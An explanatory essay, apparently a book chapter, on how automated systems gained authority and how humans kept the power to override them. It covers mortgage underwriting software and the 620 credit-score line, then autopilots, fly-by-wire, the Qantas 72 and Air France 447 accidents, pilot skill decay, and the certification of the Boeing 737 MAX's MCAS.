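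They then compared house prices in ZIP codes where the early Loan Prospector lenders had larger or smaller shares of the market. Where that share was 4.4 percentage points higher, prices were about 1.8% higher by 1996. Early use of Desktop Underwriter had no significant effect on prices. Automation alone shortened the time between application and closing by about four days. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2018) similarly found that online lenders in 2010–2016 processed applications about 20% faster than other lenders, without more defaults. This evidence suggests that automating an old rule does little to loosen credit unless someone also changes the rule.

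The size of the effect is less certain. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's March 2024 draft put the rise in high loan-to-income lending at about 30%. The estimate fell to 18% in the January 2025 version and to about 10% in the May 2026 revision. The latest estimate deserves the most weight because it is based on more closely matched loans, but such large revisions are a reason for caution. The comparison is also limited to 27 lenders, and it uses loan-to-income ratios because the lending records of the time didn't include debt payments.

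Discussing an early draft by Johnson alone at a 2021 conference, the economist James Vickery (2021) pointed out that lenders had not adopted the systems at random, and that the effects looked large for lenders that usually had less than 5% of a local market. Later versions answer much of the first objection by using Desktop Underwriter lenders for comparison. The second still partly holds. If lenders with 4.4% of a market make two more high-ratio loans in every hundred, the local share of such loans rises by less than 0.1 percentage points. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that a 1.8% price rise goes with an increase of about one percentage point in that share. The rest of the increase might come from these lenders winning more business, competitors following them, or higher prices making people borrow more, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

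### From a local effect to a national one

The January 2025 version attributed more than half of US house price growth between 1993 and 2002 to the new rules, with estimates from 44% to 77% depending on the assumptions. The 2026 revision drops that claim and instead estimates that the spread of the two systems predicts a cumulative price rise of 16% between 1993 and 2005.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan get both figures by extending the result for a few early lenders to the whole country. They assume that later adopters had the same effect on prices, and that Desktop Underwriter did too after Fannie Mae introduced similar rules around 1997. They call these assumptions strong. A few lenders can expand in one town without affecting the national cost of borrowing, but if every lender expands at once, mortgage rates may rise and offset part of the effect. They argue that investors supplied much more money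 for mortgages during these years, which would have kept rates down. This is plausible, but it means the national result depends on investors as well as software.

The two studies agree that lenders loosened income limits in the 1990s. Foote and colleagues doubted that this raised prices much, because prices had not risen faster in low-income areas. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's finding that borrowers at all income levels benefited weakens that argument. But their comparison of lenders ends in 1996, so it can't show what caused the much faster growth in borrowing after 2000. In the 2018 version of their paper, *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting*, Foote and colleagues also acknowledged that the technology may have helped the boom grow by making it easier for people to act on their optimism. Most likely, the new rules raised prices early on by an uncertain amount, and expectations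 mattered more later.

### When many lenders share one rule

A shared system also makes lenders more alike. When 500 lenders use their own judgment, some will be too generous and others too strict, so their mistakes partly cancel out. But when they all use Loan Prospector, one change at Freddie Mac loosens or tightens lending at every lender. Each may think it is being careful because its standards match everyone else's.

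Johnson and Tzur-Ilan tested this with pairs of counties. If one Loan Prospector lender has 10% of the market in one county and a different one has 10% in another, no lender links the two markets. But they treat the two lenders as one and count a link of 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.01. After 1993, house prices moved together more closely in pairs with stronger links of this kind. This matters today because about two thirds of US mortgages made in 2023 went through one of the two systems. A supervisor who inspects lenders one at a time could easily miss this risk.

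### Subprime lending and the 620 line

The loans most associated with the crash came largely from subprime lenders, which charged higher rates to riskier borrowers and at first showed little interest in the two systems. During the 2000s these lenders sold many of their loans to private investors, who judged the loans largely by a few reported facts such as the borrower's credit score.

One dispute about these loans goes back to a letter that Freddie Mac sent to lenders in July 1995. The letter recommended a basic review for borrowers with credit scores above 660, a fuller one for those between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one for those below 620. Fannie Mae soon recommended the same cut-offs. Someone with a score of 619 could therefore expect much closer scrutiny than someone with 621, though their risk was almost the same.

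Benjamin Keys and colleagues used this line in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), a study of subprime loans made without full proof of income. Loans just above 620 were easier to sell to investors, and they defaulted more often than loans just below it. Keys and his colleagues concluded that lenders had checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to pass on the risk. In *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014), Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman argued instead that lenders were following the 1995 guidance and would have done so whether or not they planned to sell the loans. In some of their data, defaults jumped at 620 although the chance of a sale did not.

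If Bubb and Kaufman are right, the jump in defaults at 620 is not evidence that selling loans made lenders careless, though selling may have done so in other ways. Both explanations imply that lenders checked applications less carefully above 620. The guidance directed underwriters to apply the most scrutiny below that score, which also signaled that they could apply less above it.

Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig described a related problem in *The Failure of Models that Predict Failure* (2015). A model is fitted to loans made under one set of lending practices, and lenders may change those practices once investors rely on the model. Suppose 100 people with a score of 640 apply for a loan, and a loan officer turns away the 50 whose jobs look insecure. Of the 50 she accepts, 5% default, so the model assigns a 5% risk of default to a score of 640. Later the lender can sell any loan with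 that score, and nobody checks applicants' jobs. If 15% of the insecure group default, the default rate for all 100 is 10%, twice what the model predicts.

Rajan and colleagues found that as lenders sold more of their subprime loans between 1997 and 2006, a model based on the earlier years increasingly underestimated defaults, especially for borrowers whose unreported information mattered most. The model had depended on a human check outside it, so it became less accurate when lenders dropped that check. Straka (2012), in *Where Business Models Worked, and Didn't, and Are Most Needed Now*, warned against general talk of a "failure of models" and stressed that mortgage models had continued to work in some places. Freddie Mac's scorecard and the subprime models could both use sound statistics, but a model's forecasts hold only while lenders keep choosing borrowers in much the same way.

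### What lawmakers and the agencies rebuilt

After prices fell, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made lenders buy back more of the loans that had broken their guidelines. According to Foote and colleagues, this led lenders to follow the guidelines more carefully and probably lengthened the time a mortgage took. The buybacks were a check on the information lenders entered into the systems, which a better formula could not have provided. From 2012 the two companies relaxed this check by setting time limits on their buyback demands.

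Congress went further in 2010 by requiring lenders to make a reasonable, documented judgment that a borrower can repay. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule took effect in January 2014. It gave lenders legal protection for "qualified mortgages", which under the general definition required a debt-to-income ratio of no more than 43%.

The Bureau added a large temporary exemption to this limit. A loan that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy counted as a qualified mortgage even if the borrower's debt-to-income ratio was above 43%, as long as it met some other conditions, such as not having certain risky features. Lenders could establish that a loan was eligible for purchase by running the application through Desktop Underwriter or Loan Prospector. So for much of the market, lenders could exceed the legal debt limit with approval from the same systems that had relaxed the old one.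 The Bureau feared that a strict limit would cut off credit to people who could repay, and default statistics gave some support to this concern.

By the time the exemption ended in October 2022, the Bureau had replaced the 43% limit with a test based mainly on the loan's price. Under this test, most mortgages qualify if their annual rate is less than 2.25 percentage points above a market benchmark. Lenders still have to document income and consider debts, which rules out the undocumented loans of the boom. But the test relies on lenders to charge more for risky loans, and in a boom they may not see the risk.

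The 620 cutoff lasted longer. By the time News 12 reported on mortgage software, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had made 620 the minimum score for a conventional loan and required lenders to use Classic FICO, a formula based on data from the 1990s. In July 2025 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, said lenders could use a newer rival, VantageScore 4.0. That November, Fannie Mae dropped the 620 minimum for loans that go through Desktop Underwriter, so the system now weighs a low score against the rest of the application.

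## Autopilots, fly-by-wire and the pilot's power to override

The law makes the captain the final authority on every flight, so pilots have formally kept more power over their machines than loan officers have. But a pilot who takes over from an autopilot may have less than a minute to work out what has gone wrong, in an aircraft he has hardly flown by hand for months, while an underwriter who doubts a program's answer can leave the file until the next day. Aviation has unusually good evidence on whether pilots can still use their power after years of rarely needing it, because investigators publish detailed accounts of failures and researchers can test pilots in simulators.

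### From Sperry's stabiliser to the two-pilot cockpit

In June 1914 Lawrence Sperry flew past the judges of a safety competition near Paris with his hands in the air while his mechanic climbed out onto the wing. An automatic stabilizer kept the aircraft steady. Its gyroscopes, which keep their direction when the aircraft tilts, sensed each tilt. The device then moved the control surfaces to correct it, but Sperry still decided where to go.

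Automatic landing gave the machine much more authority, because there is little room for error near the ground. In June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers aboard. Regulators then let airlines land in worse weather in stages. Each stage had a minimum visibility and a decision height, at which the pilot must abandon the landing unless the runway or its lights are in sight. The figures have varied over time and between countries, but these are typical.

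| Category | Decision height | Minimum visibility along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 550 metres |
| II | 100 feet | 300 metres |
| IIIA | Below 100 feet, or none | 175 metres |
| IIIB | Below 50 feet, or none | 50 metres |

An airliner approaching at 140 knots descends about 12 feet a second. A pilot who first sees the runway at 200 feet has about 16 seconds before touchdown, and one who sees it at 100 feet has about eight. On an approach with no decision height, the pilot may never see enough to land by hand, and can then override the autopilot only by abandoning the landing. Regulators therefore required automatic landing systems to cope with their own faults. The standards for landing airliners in very low visibility call for two or three sets of autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. These requirements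 were introduced at the same time as the authority they limited, which supports the view that machines gained authority gradually and within bounds.

Automation also reduced the number of people in the cockpit. Most large jets of the 1960s carried a flight engineer, who watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Computers gradually took over that monitoring. Despite objections from pilots' unions, a US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of airliners. By the end of the decade, even the newest Boeing 747 had a crew of two.

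### How fly-by-wire works

In older airliners, cables ran from the pilot's controls to the control surfaces or to the hydraulic machinery that moved them. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire. When its pilot pulls back on the sidestick, the following happens:

1. Sensors measure how far he has pulled the stick and send the measurement to the flight control computers.
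2. The computers treat it as a request for a result. In pitch, the result is a load factor, which is the lift on the aircraft as a multiple of its weight (1 g in level flight).
3. They read the aircraft's speed, its attitude and its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.
4. They compare the request with the aircraft's limits. However hard he pulls, they allow no more than about 2.5 g, and they stop raising the nose before the wing stalls.
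5. They work out how far to move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose, and signal hydraulic actuators to move them.
6. They measure the response and correct it many times a second. If he lets go of the stick, the aircraft roughly holds its flight path.

Airbus calls this "normal law". If too many sensors or computers fail, the system gives pilots more authority by changing to "alternate law", which has fewer protections, or to "direct law", in which the stick directly sets the position of the control surfaces.

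### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus's limits are hard, meaning the pilot can't exceed them in normal law. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner, which entered service in 1995. If the pilot banks the plane beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but she can bank further by pushing harder.

Hard limits help most when a pilot has no time for fine judgment. If he sees a mountain ahead, he can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the lift the wing can provide. With a soft limit, a frightened pilot has to judge how close he is to stalling. The captain who landed an A320 on the Hudson River in January 2009 could pull fully back without stalling, though US investigators also found that the software had weakened his last attempts to raise the nose.

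Defenders of soft limits point to emergencies that no designer planned for. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific before its crew pulled out at around 5 g. The pullout damaged the aircraft, but everyone survived. A limit of 2.5 g might have left the crew too little height to recover, although hard limits on bank might have prevented the dive. Soft limits also let a pilot override a computer that is wrong, with the risk that the pilot will mistakenly override a correct one.

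Accident statistics don't settle the argument. Both makers' fly-by-wire aircraft crash very rarely, and they differ in many other ways.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), a report by Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, the autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them spurious. About two minutes after the first false readings, the flight control computers pushed the nose down.

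The computers normally averaged the angle-of-attack values from units 1 and 2. To reject bad readings, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds if either value strayed far from the others. This method worked for almost every fault, but not when one unit sent several false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The computers then acted on a false angle of attack, as if the aircraft were about to stall.

The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed within three minutes, and the crew diverted to the nearest suitable airport. The pilots had little chance to override such a short command. Soft limits would have let them resist it, but only after it had started.

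Airbus did not find the flaw in the early 1990s, despite peer reviews, a formal safety assessment and simulations. There was also a warning in 2006, when the same unit on the same aircraft failed in the same way without causing a dive. The ATSB counted one such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, within the rate certification rules allowed for an event this severe.

Airbus then redesigned the calculation so that no single unit's false data could affect it. This protects against any fault in one unit, not just badly timed spikes. The 737 MAX's MCAS software later failed partly because it relied on a single sensor.

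### Air France 447

Eight months after the Qantas accident, another A330, Air France flight 447, crashed after its automation returned control to the pilots. It was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigator. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to alternate law.

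| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The less experienced co-pilot takes control at 35,000 feet and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | His colleague announces that they have lost the speed readings |
| About 30 seconds | The speed display on the left becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at 10,000 feet a minute |
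| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The co-pilot only needed to keep the aircraft level with modest corrections, but he climbed steeply to about 38,000 feet, losing speed, and kept raising the nose after the stall warning began. He and his colleagues never recognised the stall, and everyone aboard died.

The equipment made the stall hard to recognise. The crew got no message that the speed readings disagreed, though the computers had detected it. The flight director, which shows the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times, and at one stage it indicated nose-up. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. If the pilot then lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid and the warning started again, and at least twice he responded by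 pulling back.

The protections may also have encouraged a common but false belief that the aircraft couldn't stall. In normal law the computers would have prevented the stall, but in alternate law they didn't. The BEA thought the co-pilot might have shared this belief and might not have grasped the difference between the two laws.

He had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he had flown by hand for five minutes on each, the total would have been less than three hours, all at low altitude. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. Their simulator stalls took place at about 10,000 feet, with a warning they were expecting. The airline had never taught high-altitude hand flying, because the autopilot normally did that part of the job, so strictly speaking the skill had not eroded.

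Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise before and had landed safely, which counts against the idea that any crew would have crashed. But many of them hadn't used the required procedure, and some had dismissed the stall warning as false. These incidents were only a mild test of the pilots' ability to override the automation, but because the flights stayed close to their intended paths, Air France, Airbus and the regulators considered the procedure an adequate safeguard and concentrated on replacing the probes. Air France had fitted new probes to the first aircraft two days before the crash.

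### What pilots forget

One crash can't show how pilots in general would cope. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, each with about 17,800 hours of experience, in a simulator at NASA with different amounts of automation. Only two said they ever practised without the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director, and none practised navigating without the flight computer.

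The pilots' handling was rusty but mostly sound. During the arrival they missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with full automation and 15% when flying by hand on basic instruments, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards.

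The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then made the instruments fail. When the altimeter in front of the pilot lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots drifted more than 300 feet from their altitude, although correct altimeters were in view. When all the airspeed readings became false, as they did for a time on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Unlike the Air France co-pilot, 14 of them responded correctly to the first warning by lowering the nose, but they had trouble working out why the warning kept going off.

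About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more set off the stall warning more often (a correlation of 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that following the automation closely helps to preserve these skills. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

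The pilots were few and were volunteers. They took the test only once, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost. Their co-pilot had instructions not to point out problems, which made the task harder than a real flight. Still, the findings match a 1971 experiment in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their physical skills but lost many of the mental ones.

A larger study, published by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann in 2016, gives more cause for concern about physical skills. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, who had to fly a precise approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. A pilot's ability to override the automation can therefore decay even after thousands of hours of flying, but the comparison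 also suggests that regular practice preserves it.

Regulators have mostly responded by asking for more practice, as Bainbridge proposed in 1983. In January 2013 the FAA advised airlines to encourage hand flying when conditions are suitable, and in 2022 it published longer advice on managing the flight path. An FAA rule of November 2013 requires airlines to train pilots in full stalls, unreliable airspeed and manual arrivals, and gave them until March 2019 to start. After Air France 447, the BEA had asked for compulsory stall exercises at high altitude. Such practice may not be enough. The pilots in Casner's study who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument failures did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures and the crew knows that one is coming.

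### Why flying became safer anyway

Flying became far safer in the decades when pilots were handing over this work. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. A nearly 40-fold fall would not be expected if lost skill were making flying more dangerous overall.

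Automation has probably helped make flying safer. Autopilots don't tire, automatic landing reduces mistakes in fog, and envelope protection prevents some stalls. But over the same period engines became more reliable, airlines taught crews to challenge a captain's mistakes, and new equipment warned pilots of high ground and gave instructions for avoiding other aircraft. Investigators also kept finding faults for manufacturers to fix. Comparing older and newer aircraft doesn't separate these causes, since the newer ones have better engines and warning systems as well as more automation.

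The overall accident rate is also a poor measure of whether the override works. Suppose automation prevents ten accidents a year and causes one because the crew can't take over properly. There are nine fewer accidents a year, but the crew's power to take over still fails when they need it. Better training might prevent that accident without losing the other gains.

### Landing without a pilot

Some small aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot collapses. Garmin, a maker of aircraft electronics, developed Emergency Autoland after a loss of cabin pressure disabled the crew of a Learjet in 1999 and all six people aboard died. The system can start by itself or when a passenger presses a button. It chooses an airport, flies there, makes radio calls, lands and stops the engines. The FAA first approved it in 2020, and by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had it (Daleo, 2026, *More Than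 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). A few weeks earlier, US and European regulators had approved automatic emergency landing for another aircraft, the Pilatus PC-12 PRO (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

The system's only recorded emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The pilots were conscious and putting on oxygen masks when the system engaged automatically. They decided to leave it on, and it landed the plane near Denver. Their employer said they had been ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

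The Air Current points out that regulators had approved the system for a different situation, in which no pilot could fly and the aircraft would otherwise almost certainly crash. Garmin could therefore meet a lower standard of reliability than airliner systems must. The comparison of risks changes when a conscious pilot could land by hand. Garmin had also worried more that frightened passengers might touch the wrong controls than about what a working pilot would need. A recording suggests that the crew could transmit only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled the automatic landing. The flight manual doesn't mention that the system can't abandon a landing and try again.

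These pilots had an override but lacked some of the information they needed to decide when to use it. Their safe landing is also weak evidence that the system is reliable, because a system that worked only half the time would have had an even chance of landing them safely. Garmin says it is learning from the event, and the FAA said it would investigate.

### One pilot in the cruise

Airliners might also fly with one pilot at the controls in cruise while the other rests, which regulators call extended minimum crew operations. A further step would put only one pilot on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a project on both ideas and set the condition that they be at least as safe as current flights. EASA reports that the researchers tested crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024.

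A study concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, safety equal to that of two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", in the words of EASA's summary, even if the second pilot is absent only in cruise. The risks it couldn't adequately reduce included a pilot falling ill or asleep, and the loss of a colleague to catch mistakes, according to afm.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). The finding doesn't prove that flying with one pilot is dangerous, but it leaves the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot. The regulator refused to extend automation's role without waiting for an accident to force that decision. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, welcomed the result, as FLYER reported, though its members also have jobs at stake.

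Air France 447 shows both the value and the limits of a second pilot. After the autopilot disconnected in cruise, the co-pilot who wasn't flying noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The BEA judged his instructions imprecise but good enough to manage the situation for a short time. His colleague briefly lowered the nose, but not by enough. A lone pilot would have had no such warning unless the aircraft supplied it. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA wants cockpits that can monitor a pilot's health and manage the workload, with automatic backups for safety, before it reconsiders single-pilot operations.

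## MCAS and the limits set on it after two crashes

Regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, so the Boeing 737 MAX is a test of whether outside review catches an increase in an automated system's authority before a failure reveals it. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was software that could move part of the aircraft's tail without a command from the pilots. Boeing widened the software's authority in March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft. The FAA had plenty of time to examine the change, and its staff watched the new version in flight tests, but they did not recognise the danger.

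### Why the aircraft had MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320 and believed it had no time to design an aircraft from scratch. It decided to put larger engines on the 737, a 1967 design that sits too low for them to fit in the old position. Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

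The new position changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. According to the FAA (2020), the control column felt lighter than FAA rules allow as the aircraft approached a stall or turned tightly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software. If the angle of attack passed a threshold while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder on the column, as the rules required. Unlike envelope protection, MCAS was meant to give the controls the right feel.

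The stabiliser was a powerful surface to use for this purpose. Pilots normally use it to trim the aircraft, which means setting it to hold a steady attitude without constant pressure on the column. The column moves the elevators, smaller surfaces behind the stabiliser. If the stabiliser moves far enough, the elevators can't counter it even when the pilot pulls the column all the way back.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

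Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and conditions that airline passengers hardly ever experience. It acted only if both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Control surfaces have less effect at those speeds, so Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

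The New York Times reported in 2019 that the redesign also removed the g-force condition, because an aircraft can stall at low speed without much g-force. Without that condition, a false angle-of-attack reading would trigger MCAS even in ordinary level flight, which the old version would have prevented.

Both figures limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in a single activation, but not the total movement over repeated activations. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full command took about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt and reverse it with a switch on the control wheel. But if the angle of attack still appeared high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS gave another command of the same size, starting from the stabiliser's current position.

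If a pilot reverses up to one degree of movement after each MCAS command, he fully undoes every command under the 0.6-degree limit. With the limit at 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser is still 1.5 degrees out of position after his first correction and 4 degrees out after the second command.

Boeing knew how to build a safer version of MCAS before the crashes, because it had already put a system of the same name on the KC-46, a US Air Force tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the tanker's version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Its pilots could also stop it by pulling back on the controls. On the 737 MAX, MCAS bypassed the switch that would normally have let pilots do this.

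### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX with no more than 16 hours of training and no simulator sessions. In 2013 a group of employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also moves the stabiliser. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA accepted the plan.

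On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee's staff could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

Boeing says it never hid MCAS and told regulators many times that the system's range had grown to include low speeds. The committee's staff accept that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS and sometimes described the system as new. But in a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training officials about that expansion. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022.

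An international panel examined the FAA's role. According to Bellamy (2019), the panel included the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of Canada, China and Europe. The House committee's staff rely heavily on its report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. Separate groups in the FAA had received fragments of information about MCAS, so nobody there saw the whole system.

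The panel thought that FAA engineers who understood MCAS would probably have demanded an issue paper, a formal document for working through a difficult design question. It believed such a paper would have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators. Boeing and the FAA produced 88 issue papers on the 737 MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS.

### How Boeing came to certify its own work

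The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so US law lets it delegate certification work to manufacturers. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing employees inspected Boeing's designs and approved them on the FAA's behalf. They were supposed to put the FAA's interests first while Boeing paid their salaries. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

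The FAA at first planned to review the most relevant documents itself. In April 2015 it decided to review the stabiliser safety analysis, which covered MCAS. Boeing submitted a revised analysis in November 2016, and the next month the FAA accepted it and delegated the final approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA found errors in a second analysis, which covered the flight control computers, and rejected it. It told Boeing to correct the analysis and then approve it. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

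The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported, and that its limited involvement left it unable to judge Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that some Boeing employees who did the FAA's work had faced "undue pressures".

Supporters of delegation argue that a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. An advisory committee appointed by the US transportation secretary broadly endorsed the delegation system in January 2020, though it found that no rule had required anyone to assess the risk of the aircraft as a whole. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed its own handling of MCAS and drafted a report that found gaps in Boeing's information but no breach of the rules. If that is right, the rules would have allowed the same thing to happen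 again.

Better information might not have been enough, because FAA managers could overrule the agency's experts. In a separate dispute over the 737 MAX, at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, concluded that the design did too little to protect the rudder cable from fragments of a broken engine. They had no power to make Boeing fix the problem, and managers approved the design anyway.

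There is also some evidence that the check was weakening before the crashes. The US Government Accountability Office found that enforcement actions by the FAA's certification office fell by 90% between 2012 and 2019. The FAA had adopted a policy in 2015 of correcting violations through counselling and training where it could, so the fall doesn't prove that the FAA had become lax, but the FAA had not evaluated whether the policy worked.

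### The four-second assumption

Boeing's safety case for MCAS depended on how fast pilots would react. Engineers rate each possible failure by its likely consequences, and a more serious rating requires stronger protection. Under FAA guidance, no single fault should be able to cause a catastrophic failure, meaning one likely to kill several people or destroy the aircraft. If Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic, it could hardly have defended a design that used one sensor at a time.

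Boeing assumed that pilots would treat a false activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they train for, and would respond within about four seconds. In simulator tests in 2012, one Boeing pilot did so with his colleague's help, so Boeing rated the failure as hazardous, one step below catastrophic. Another test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. An engineer asked whether Boeing should adopt the higher rating, since some pilots might not recognise the problem quickly enough, but Boeing kept the lower one. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee's staff found no sign that anyone passed it to the FAA.

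Later questions from Boeing's own engineers had no more effect. In December 2015, one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled with repeated activations, a colleague wrote that fighting MCAS could leave the plane badly out of trim, but he didn't consider this a safety issue. Participants in a review meeting that month decided that pilots could manage a false reading and that no redesign was necessary.

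In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found a basic flaw in Boeing's simulator tests, which had made the stabiliser move by itself but had not reproduced the other effects of a broken sensor. A false angle of attack also produces false speed and altitude readings and sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Pilots in a real emergency would have to work out which of several warnings to deal with first. The safety board compared three flights on which MCAS acted on false data and found that the crews responded differently on each, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

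The international panel also questioned the FAA's guidance on pilot reaction times. It found no studies to support the guidance and noted that pilots in real accidents had sometimes taken much longer to react. A more diligent reviewer could therefore have checked Boeing's figure against the guidance and still approved an unsafe design.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people aboard died. The failure developed as follows:

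1. One of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors gave readings that were much too high. It was a replacement that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly, and nobody had caught the mistake.
2. The stick shaker started, and the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. An alert that should have told the pilots that the sensors disagreed didn't work, because Boeing had mistakenly linked it to an optional gauge.
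3. The pilots raised the flaps, which allowed MCAS to act. It was using the faulty sensor and pushed the nose down.
4. The captain trimmed the nose back up. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS pushed it down again.
5. This happened more than 20 times. Eventually the stabiliser was so far out of position that the pilots couldn't hold the nose up with the control column.

The pilots could have stopped MCAS at any time by using two switches between their seats to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. But they didn't know MCAS existed, and a stabiliser that moves, stops and starts again doesn't look much like the continuous runaway they had trained for.

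The evening before, another crew had faced the same false readings on the same aircraft, turned off the switches and flown on to Jakarta. From that flight, the FAA concluded that "an average crew with no prior awareness" could work out the problem and deal with it. This was weak evidence for such a general conclusion, because an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit had helped that crew. The FAA was also generalising from a single success, even though it already knew of a crash in which the crew had failed.

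On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, as a temporary measure while Boeing worked on the software. Neither the order nor Boeing's bulletin mentioned MCAS, though Boeing described the system in a message to airlines three days later. In a December risk analysis, the FAA estimated that without a permanent fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly, but it let the aircraft keep flying.

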